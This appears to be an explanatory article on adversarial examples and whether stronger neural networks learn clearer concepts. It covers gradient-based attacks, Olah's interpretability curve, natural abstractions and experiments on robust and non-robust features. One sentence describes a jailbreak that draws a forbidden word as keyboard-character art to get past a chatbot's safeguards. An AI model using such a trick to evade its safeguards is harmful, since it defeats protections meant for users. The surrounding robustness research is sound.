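# Do stronger neural networks understand concepts better? What adversarial examples show about what they learn

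## Concepts, features and adversarial examples

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, until most of the outputs are right. An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a network err where a person would not. In the best-known kind, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence.

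These failures occur in networks that otherwise perform very well. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a standard image classifier that puts 94.78% of its test pictures in the right category. Its accuracy drops to 0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by about 3% of its range. Go programs that beat champions lose to a trick that would not fool a beginner. Whether such a network understands what a dog or a captured stone is depends partly on what "understands" means, and researchers use that word and several related ones loosely.

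### Concepts, features and representations

A concept is a category or property that a person or a network can apply to new cases, such as "cat", or "living group" in Go, which means a set of stones that the opponent can no longer capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three views of what a concept is: a symbol in the mind, an abstract meaning, or an ability, such as telling cats from non-cats and drawing inferences about cats. The ability view is the easiest to test on a machine, because it doesn't require deciding whether the machine has a mind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and adds that it need not have a natural human description. A network could therefore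 have orderly concepts that humans don't have.

A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and uses, such as a curved edge, a furry texture or the positive tone of a sentence. People may or may not have a word for it. A representation is the pattern of internal activity, a long list of numbers, with which the network encodes an input. The literature mixes these up. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a property of the picture and sometimes a component inside the network. Philosophers call the first the content and the second the vehicle, a distinction like the one between an animal and the word for it. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for the vehicle, meaning a geometric structure in the network's activity (such as a direction) that predicts a concept's presence and causally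 affects the output. The distinction is useful because two networks can respond to the same property of a picture and encode it in quite different patterns.

"Representation" also has a strict use. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several sciences use the term, starts by treating representations as internal states that have meaning or stand in for something else. Machine-learning papers often apply the word to any pattern of activity between input and output. This looser use is harmless as long as nobody assumes that a pattern stands for cats just because it appears when the network is given a picture of one.

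### What counts as understanding a concept

The most common test of whether a network understands a concept is how often it agrees with people on ordinary cases, such as photographs or exam questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work well for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. A network's mistakes may not follow the same patterns as people's.

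The team asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example or for an edit, and a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would fail half. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models tested are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models, but it remains true that a test that suffices for people may not suffice for a network.

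"Understanding" can also mean that the network contains an internal variable that tracks the concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), describes what would count as evidence for this. Its main example is a pattern that researchers found in 2024 inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and at pictures of it. Its activity peaked only for that bridge, not for bridges or landmarks in general. A pattern that merely correlated with the bridge could behave the same way, so the researchers also tested whether the model used it. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to turn every conversation to the bridge and described its own physical form as the bridge, which showed that it was using the pattern.

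The most demanding meaning of understanding a concept is applying it correctly to unusual cases, such as a cat in fog, a Go position that no expert would create, or a photograph that an attacker has altered. Many philosophers hold that a real concept must allow for mistakes. Beckmann and Queloz discuss one account on which training gives an internal state the function of indicating X, so that its activity in response to Y is an error and not just another response. On that account, calling an adversarial example a misapplied concept assumes that the network has the concept.

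Adversarial examples directly test only this last ability, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took them to suggest that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, an image that Mancoridis and colleagues used again a decade later. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives a reason for caution, drawing on the old distinction in cognitive science between competence and performance. A student who knows the material can fail an exam out of anxiety. Likewise, a network that mislabels an altered image of a dog may have no variable for "dog", or may have one and fail to use it properly, and the wrong label doesn't show which.

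### What counts as a stronger model

"Stronger" can also mean several things. A model can have more weights, be trained on more data, score better at its task, or use more computation when it runs. A Go program uses more computation when it searches through possible continuations before moving, as does a language model when it writes out its reasoning before answering.

Different measures of a model's strength usually rise together, but not always. When Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged a network that reads handwritten digits from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, its test error with ordinary training rose from 0.94% to 1.14%. A Go program generally plays better with more time to search, even though its network, including any concepts it holds, stays the same. So models could gain clearer concepts from more data but not from more weights, and evidence about one kind of strength does not apply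 to the others.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Such attacks are older than modern deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces them to a 1988 paper and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks. Battista Biggio led one group. The other, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

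Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to search for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. In one demonstration, a network labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. With larger random noise, the network still classified 51% of the digits correctly.

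The search uses the same mathematics as training. Training computes, for each weight, how the network's error would change if that weight rose slightly. This set of numbers is the gradient, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient for the pixels instead, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the error. Szegedy and colleagues did this with a slow optimiser. Goodfellow and colleagues cut it down to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

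η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the measure of error and η the change to the image. Every pixel moves by the full amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the error more. At an ε of 0.25, people can see the change but still read the digits easily. A digit-reading network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, changed its label for a photograph at an ε of 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Later methods take many small steps and bring the image back within ε of the original after each one.

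The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps. Other budgets limit the total change to the image. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted.

Some attacks have no numerical limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier, and a forbidden word, drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters, that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. In attacks on Go programs, the attacker plays legal moves. In these cases there is no such limit to guarantee that a person would see through the trick, so researchers have to show it some other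 way.

### A worked example

A simple calculation helps explain how imperceptible changes can add up to a wrong answer. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "not cat" if it is negative. In this example, the image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 inputs. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the budget, which is the most any input can change, is 8/255, or about 0.031.

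To push the score down, the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 shifts point the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down. Most of the shifts cancel. The total averages zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

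√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

Each input has moved as far as before, but the effect is about 55 times smaller. A picture with a score of 0.5 falls to −0.46 under the attack and is classified as "not cat", whereas under the coin tosses its score typically stays between 0.48 and 0.52. The ratio between the two effects is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photographs, it is about 388.

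Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general formula (budget × average weight × number of inputs) and tested it on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on attacked ones. To a human eye, the pattern of changes had no obvious connection to either digit.

Deep networks are not linear, so the arithmetic applies to them only roughly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the arithmetic to explain why they are vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks behave less linearly along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The calculation shows that many inputs and well-chosen signs are enough to make a classifier fragile. It does not settle why deep networks are fragile, and there are several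 competing explanations.

### Noise, defences and transfer

The factor of 55 is also why a good score on noisy pictures is such weak evidence of resistance to attacks. A noise test estimates how often a random change causes an error, while an attacker needs only one change that does. Ordinary corruption, such as fog, blur or heavy compression, differs from both random noise and attacks. It may alter the picture by far more than 8/255 and be obvious to anyone, but nobody has chosen it to defeat a particular network, so a network that classifies foggy pictures correctly can still fail under attack.

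In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels, and the attacks are continually updated to target its current weights. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues found that this cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of up to the same size per pixel, and those networks still failed on 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise. The adversarially trained network still made mistakes, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 81.4%. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the most promising defences, though it reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

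Those error rates come from a single, one-step attack, so they overstate the defence's strength. The stricter measure is robust accuracy, which Salvatore and colleagues define as the share of test images for which no change within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a set of the strongest known attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, which a stronger attack can later lower. This has happened often. Vassilev and colleagues note the field's history of defences that worked against weak attacks and then failed against better ones.

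An attacker can fool a network without access to its weights. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or entirely separate training data. Because of this property, called transfer, an attacker can train a substitute model, build adversarial images against it, and use them on the real target. In the digit experiment, the adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the images built against the ordinary network, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those built against the adversarially trained one. Adversarial examples would rarely transfer if they exploited only accidents of one network's training, so different networks must share at least part of the weakness.

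## The view that stronger models form clearer concepts

On the most optimistic account, adversarial examples fool networks because the networks' concepts are still immature. A weak network has only a rough substitute for the concept "cat", and an attacker exploits the gap between the two. As networks get stronger, the gap should close and the attacks should stop working. An observation about which networks people find easy to interpret supports this view, as do arguments that the world pushes capable learners towards the same concepts.

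### Olah's curve

Chris Olah works on interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, and led a team on it at OpenAI in 2019. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) presented a graph that Olah used to explain his outlook. It plots how easily people can understand a model's inner workings against the model's strength. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah replied in the comments that it was pretty accurate.

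The curve starts high because a very simple model, such as a linear regression, has one coefficient for each input, and anyone can read them. But a model that is easy to read may not have good concepts. The linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s is in this part of the curve, and it failed almost completely under adversarial attack.

The curve then drops into the "valley of confused abstractions", a name used in later discussions. In Olah's theory, mid-sized models are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the full concepts their task requires, so they use confused ones that only roughly match those concepts. For example, a network too small to represent cats in every pose might combine a detector for pointed ears with one for whisker-like lines. That combination would be less accurate than "cat" and harder to describe.

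Olah found that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, had clearer and more interpretable concepts than AlexNet, from 2012. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached roughly human performance.

Beyond human level the curve falls again, because models move on to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people. A commenter asked Olah where he would place AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that taught itself to play far better than any human. Olah answered, in what he called wild speculation, that the program must have abstractions that human players lack, though he hoped people could understand them with effort. He pictured the downward slope as a series of extremely useful concepts that take more and more work to master. Hubinger suspected that the final drop had more to do with the person interpreting the models than with the models themselves, and that a human overseer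 with enough AI assistance might keep up.

All this rested on very little data. Olah later wrote, in a comment on the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, that he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He listed the observations behind it, which he described as unsystematic impressions. A digit-reading network with no hidden layer is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) trained on digits or tiny photographs are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 easier still. The training data also changes, from digits to large photographs in a thousand categories, so we can't use these observations to separate the effect of a stronger network from that of a richer task.

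InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, which Goodfellow and colleagues fooled with a minimal change to a photograph. So the curve's best example of crisp concepts was also one of the early examples of fragility. Its concepts may only have been less confused than AlexNet's. Or a concept may look clear to a researcher and still break under attack, in which case the curve measures something other than what an attacker exploits.

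Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, made a related criticism in a review of Hubinger's post. He wrote that image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that nobody can be confident of this without knowing how the network constructs them. Researchers often study a neuron by searching for the image that activates it most, and with few limits on the search, the result is a bizarre image that resembles nothing. Filan added that even clear concepts may be hard to find. People have concepts they understand perfectly well, but neuroscientists can't identify them from the wiring of a brain.

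### A test on nine image models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the curve's upward stretch with human judges. It compared nine image models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million. The study drew about 84 units at random from each model. A unit is one of the small components whose activity researchers can record separately.

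A participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to pick which of two new photographs would activate it more. The task is easy if the unit responds to something a person can recognise, such as stripes or wheels. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models had units that were easier to interpret than GoogLeNet's, and the most recent designs scored slightly lower. The models' accuracy at classifying pictures ranged from about 60% to 85%, but units were no easier to interpret in the more accurate models or in those whose decisions were more like people's.

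The team also ran the task with synthetic images, which they made by adjusting pixels to raise a unit's activity, much as an attacker adjusts them to raise a model's error. On these images, one adversarially trained network did stand out, scoring well above the ordinary version of the same network and above every other model except GoogLeNet. Adversarial training, unlike size, helped people interpret that network's units.

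These results are evidence against the simplest version of the curve, but they are only about single units. A network can encode a concept as a pattern across many units, and that pattern could become clearer even if no single unit becomes easier to interpret.

### The valley in language models

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the valley exists in language models. In an exchange reproduced in the post on the valley, he pointed out that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but tiny versions of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are fairly easy. A one-layer transformer is easier to interpret than a large one, so it seemed to him that the curve for language models only goes down.

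The post's writer suggested in reply that one-layer transformers might sit on the high left end of the curve and the large models of the time might still be in the valley. A model like GPT-2, released in 2019, might be too small to have one concept for both "cheese" and its French equivalent, "fromage", while a stronger model would. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to the bridge in many languages, fits this prediction. But if a model that is easy to interpret can be placed on the left and one that is hard to interpret in the valley, almost any result fits the curve, unless there is an independent way to tell how far along the axis a model is.

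Another commenter proposed changing the vertical axis to how much of a model's ability people can explain. Tiny transformers are almost fully readable, but they do very little. On that measure, the original shape might return even for language.

Olah's own comment offered several explanations for his observations:

- Weak models can't express the true concepts and use messy rules of thumb instead. This was the original idea.
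- Networks with easy training data may overfit, which means learning details of particular examples that don't carry over to new ones. Networks trained on varied photographs would then be easier to read because of the data.
- The models may differ in superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, as overlapping directions. The features could be perfectly sensible and merely tangled together.
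- Overfitting may make superposition worse, since a feature that responds only to a few specific cases is rarely active and so is easy to store on top of others.
- The pattern may be a quirk of image models, or only of the ones he studied.

He suspected a mix of these, with superposition as the main factor in language models. Enlarging the network should help against adversarial examples if the confusion comes from a lack of capacity, but if it comes from overfitting, the network needs better data, and adding weights alone may do nothing.

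### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Olah's curve describes a pattern but doesn't explain why a stronger model should arrive at human concepts in particular. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, calls his proposed reason the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides it into three claims.

The first is abstractability, meaning that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. A gear consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth explains this by arguing that noise and chaos wipe out detail. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions soon grow until nobody can predict where any ball is. Only the number of balls,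 their total energy and the volume of the box remain predictable. He sees the same thing in the history of science. Billions of things might affect the speed of a sled on a slope, even the phase of the moon, yet controlling perhaps a dozen of them gives a consistent speed.

Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many other kinds of learner will come to use roughly the same ones. Wentworth treated the first two claims as empirical questions. He proposed testing them by simulating a system in detail and checking whether the information that reaches distant parts of it matches concepts people recognise. He hoped for theorems that would establish convergence.

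*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of this research programme, explains why learners with different aims might still need the same summaries. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because the effects of those movements are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. The effects of the cat's position and direction do reach it, and knowing them would matter for many goals besides escape.

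The review also points out that, for abstractions to be crisp, the hypothesis must assume that most learners choose from a roughly discrete set of concepts. For a gear, that set would contain speed and temperature but not mixtures of the two. Otherwise, one learner could track speed and temperature separately while another tracked only a weighted sum of them, and varying the weights would give a continuous range of possible concepts. Chan and colleagues judged the evidence mixed on whether different neural networks find the same abstractions.

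A theorem now covers part of the convergence claim. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different internal variables. Each agent's variable has to account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable, whatever it is, contains hers. She has one exactly when her variable Λ meets two conditions:

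Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means once Alice knows Λ, X₁ gives her no further information about X₂. Redundancy means she could work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of the gas. Alice can work out the temperature from either portion, and given the temperature, the molecules in one portion move independently of those in the other.

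The proof is short. Bob's variable must contain Λ because it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, and Λ is part of what they share. For the converse, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. Alice's guarantee must hold in both cases, so Λ must be recoverable from each. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

This guarantee is real, but it mostly doesn't cover adversarial examples. The theorem requires agreement about how likely observations are, and an attacker's altered photographs almost never occur by chance. Two agents can agree on everything likely to happen and still apply their concepts differently to a picture that only an attacker would make. Redundancy also offers limited protection. If every patch of a picture shows the colour of a bicycle, damage to one patch does no harm, but a pixel attack changes all the patches at once. The theorem also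 doesn't show that "cat" meets its two conditions, and for many sets of observations no variable meets them.

### Senses, goals and convergent evolution

Critics of the hypothesis object that a learner's concepts depend on the learner as well as on the world. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". Goals matter too, even when the senses are identical. Suppose two programs with little memory play on the same six-by-six grid. One scores points for turning the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a white rim around a black centre. The first has a use for the concept "top half" and the second for "rim".

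Defenders of the hypothesis can accept such cases. In Chan and colleagues' version, different learners may use different subsets of the natural concepts, as long as a general learner can pick up the others when it needs them. A person who has never seen snow lacks the concept but acquires it after a few examples. If the two programs shared a board, each would have to predict the other and would need both sets of concepts. But this defence risks reducing the hypothesis to the claim that similar learners in similar surroundings form similar concepts, which few people would dispute.

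*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) deliberately makes roughly that weaker claim, by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but the shape also depends on having a spine. Squid, which have no spine, look quite different. Likewise, networks and people may share the concept "apple" only because of particular features of their design and training.

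The essay's main example is an experiment by Fort and others on adversarial attacks, in which classifiers processed each image at several resolutions at once and had to give consistent answers. Changes that fooled these networks tended to make sense to people. For example, to get a cloud classified as a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and left the white areas to look like snow. On this reading, a network could learn human-like concepts from the same kind of data, but only with the right design, and greater strength alone might not have been enough. One reader replied that the most important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to nearly every learner. If that is right, the two hypotheses are closer than they appear.

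### Why training might push networks together

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a more direct argument, based on how networks learn. They propose that networks with different designs and data are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a few earlier studies had found stronger models to be more alike than weak ones. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge.

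The first reason is that every added task rules out more of the representations a network could use. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks can do so by detecting shiny metal. That shortcut fails if the network must also tell cats from foxes, count the animals and match images to captions.

The second reason is capacity. If a task has a best representation, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may settle on different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, so they should converge on it. This is close to Olah's explanation of the valley.

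But a large network can also fit its data in many more ways than a small one, which by itself would make networks less alike. The third reason, which counters this effect, is that training favours simple solutions. Huh and colleagues suggest that this preference grows with network size. It comes partly from deliberate penalties on large weights and partly from the training process itself.

They also derive the endpoint for one family of networks, which learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. In an idealised world, training ends when the similarity between the representations of two observations a and b is

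log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

The fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. If cameras and written descriptions both recorded every event completely, a network trained on pictures and one trained on text would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors lose information, and no photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also note that a system built for a single purpose might do better with shortcuts, and that AI developers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce convergence on its own. In their main comparison of language and image models, similarity rose as the models got stronger, but only to 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

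These reasons support claims about convergence better than claims about adversarial examples. A training task can rule out a representation only if the representation does badly on that task. Ordinary training includes no attacked images, so it doesn't penalize a network for failing on them, however many other tasks the network learns. Adversarial training adds the missing task. Networks could also become more like each other without becoming more like people, and attacks would then transfer between strong models even more easily than they do between weak ones.

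### What the view predicts about adversarial examples

If confused concepts cause adversarial examples, then stronger models should resist attacks better at the same perturbation budget, even without adversarial training. The changes needed to fool them should also become larger and more meaningful. For example, an attacker should have to add something like green skin and spikes to an elephant before a strong network labels it a dinosaur, and a person might hesitate over that image too. The prediction is less clear for models past human level. A network with clear concepts unlike ours might disagree with people about a picture and be right by a standard they don't know, though that could hardly justify calling an ordinary photograph of a dog an ostrich.

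Defenders of the view can reply that the networks in the famous demonstrations of adversarial examples had not reached the stage where concepts become crisp. A network with poor concepts can still match people on a task as narrow as classifying a fixed set of photographs. This reply is reasonable for GoogLeNet and for any other classifier that learned only to sort pictures into a list of categories.

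The view is harder to apply to Go. The programs that lose to a simple trick are far beyond human level at the game as a whole, so they should be past the peak of Olah's curve. Their concepts might well be alien there, but the rules determine whether a group of stones is captured, and a superior concept wouldn't change the answer. A defender could say that winning ordinary games is also too narrow a measure of strength. But if "not yet strong enough" comes to mean only "still vulnerable", no failure could count against the view. To be testable, the view needs a measure of strength that doesn't involve attacks, such as the amount of training data or performance across many unrelated tasks. If robust accuracy stayed flat while models improved greatly on such a measure, the view would be wrong about adversarial examples, even if the models' concepts had become clearer in other ways.

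## The view that networks learn predictive patterns people do not use

Ordinary training rewards a network for getting the label right, whatever features it uses. People recognise a cat by its ears, whiskers and general shape. A photograph of a cat may also contain faint pixel patterns that are common in cat pictures but that people don't notice. If these patterns help predict the label, training will lead the network to use them, and an attacker can then alter them while leaving the ears and whiskers alone.

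Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and supported it with two experiments on photographs. On their account, a fooled network has learned what the training data rewarded, which was not quite what people intended, so its mistake does not necessarily mean it learned its task badly. They call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because the altered picture is nearly the same as the original only by human standards.

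### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal in it looks. To keep the formulas simple, they use two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one (say, cats) and −1 for the other (dogs). They shift and scale every feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.

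A feature is useful if it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. In other words, label times feature, averaged over the data, is at least some positive number ρ:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

A feature is robustly useful if this still holds, for some positive number γ, after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ within the perturbation budget Δ:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

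A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its prediction without exceeding the budget.

Suppose a classifier has two measurements. A measure of ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint pixel pattern averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, but its standard deviation within each class is only 0.01. After scaling, the usefulness of ear shape is 0.71 and that of the pattern is 0.89, so the pattern is the better predictor. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.05, the usefulness of ear shape falls only slightly, to 0.67, but that of the pattern falls to −1.34, so the pattern now strongly indicates the wrong class.

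A classifier that uses only the ears is right 84% of the time normally and 83% of the time under attack. One that combines the two measurements optimally is right almost 99% of the time normally, but only about 1% of the time under attack. Training that rewards accuracy alone will produce the second classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues proved theorems about a more general version of this setting. They also described a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds a fragile one. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reached a related result for a small two-layer network. Its artificial data had sparse robust features and dense non-robust features, and the network mainly learned the non-robust ones under standard training. These proofs show that the mechanism can work, but not that real photographs contain such features.

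### Filtering a dataset

Ilyas and colleagues tested real photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. They allowed a total change of at most 0.25 or 0.5 per picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each colour value by about two of its 255 steps.

They first tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. They took an adversarially trained network, which should mostly use robust features, and recorded its final internal representation of each picture. Then they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until the network represented it in nearly the same way, and gave the result the original picture's label. Because the starting picture was random, any feature that the robust network ignored should no longer have correlated with the label. As a control, they built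 a second dataset the same way, using an ordinary network.

Finally, they trained new networks on these pictures, without any attacks during training, and tested them on the original test photographs:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
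| Ordinary training, pictures built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinary training procedure produce a partly robust network. This is evidence that vulnerability to adversarial examples does not come from the training procedure or the network's design alone.

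But the effect is weaker against larger attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust dataset and used a stronger set of attacks that could change each colour value by 4/255. One network trained on the dataset with labels kept about 12% accuracy. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that such a network kept only 2.0% accuracy when attacks could change each value by 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

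Li and colleagues took this gap to mean that robust features aren't enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues argue instead that the filtering doesn't work. A network can compute a robust-looking feature by combining many fragile ones, so a new network can learn fragile features even from filtered pictures. When they repeated the filtering procedure with the network trained on filtered pictures, the results looked much more like an ordinary network's than a robust one's. If they are right, the data influences how fragile a network becomes, but nobody has yet managed to remove the non-robust features from a dataset.

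### Training on wrong labels

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network. They then chose a wrong class for each training picture, altered the picture slightly until the network put it in that class, and changed its label to match. To a person, a picture now labeled "cat" might look like an ordinary dog with the wrong label. They trained a new network from scratch on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

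In one version, they chose the wrong class at random, and the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a set of larger photographs in nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and insects, the figure was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

In the other version, every picture was labelled as the next class in the list, so all dogs were labelled as frogs. This should be much harder, because what a person sees in the pictures now consistently predicts the wrong answer. A network that learned to recognise dogs by their ears and muzzles would call every dog in the test a frog. The network trained on these pictures still classified 43.7% of the small test photographs correctly, and 64.4% of the larger ones.

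We would expect a network to learn from the filtered dataset, because the visible content fits the labels, but here that content is useless or misleading. If the alterations had exploited only accidental flaws in the original network, a new network could have learned those flaws, but they wouldn't have helped it recognise a real dog. The alterations must therefore have contained something that also occurs in unaltered pictures of the class.

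Ilyas and colleagues also checked which signal the new network relied on by comparing its answers with both the true labels and the shifted ones. Its answers matched the true label on 43.7% of the test photographs and the shifted label on 16.2%. When they built the training pictures by attacking a robust network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% matching the true label and 65.5% the shifted one. So a new network learns the misleading visible content when the alterations contain few non-robust features, but relies mostly on those features when the alterations contain many.

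Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. The basic result is solid, but its interpretation is still debatable.

### Other explanations for the result

The alterations might contain faint traces of features that people do use. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. Trained on the randomly labelled pictures, it got 23.5% of the test photographs right, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. Trained on the pictures with shifted labels, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for the view than the 63.3%.

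*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that the alterations contain features that people can identify and that fit the new labels. This would explain part of the relabelling result without patterns unfamiliar to people. The network would be using a familiar feature that is too faint for people to notice, so it would still be relying on something they don't use when they look at the picture.

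Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody has altered the pictures. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy on the test photographs, and had it label all 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these mistakes was right on 49.7% of the test photographs. Wallace argued that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly copies the old one.

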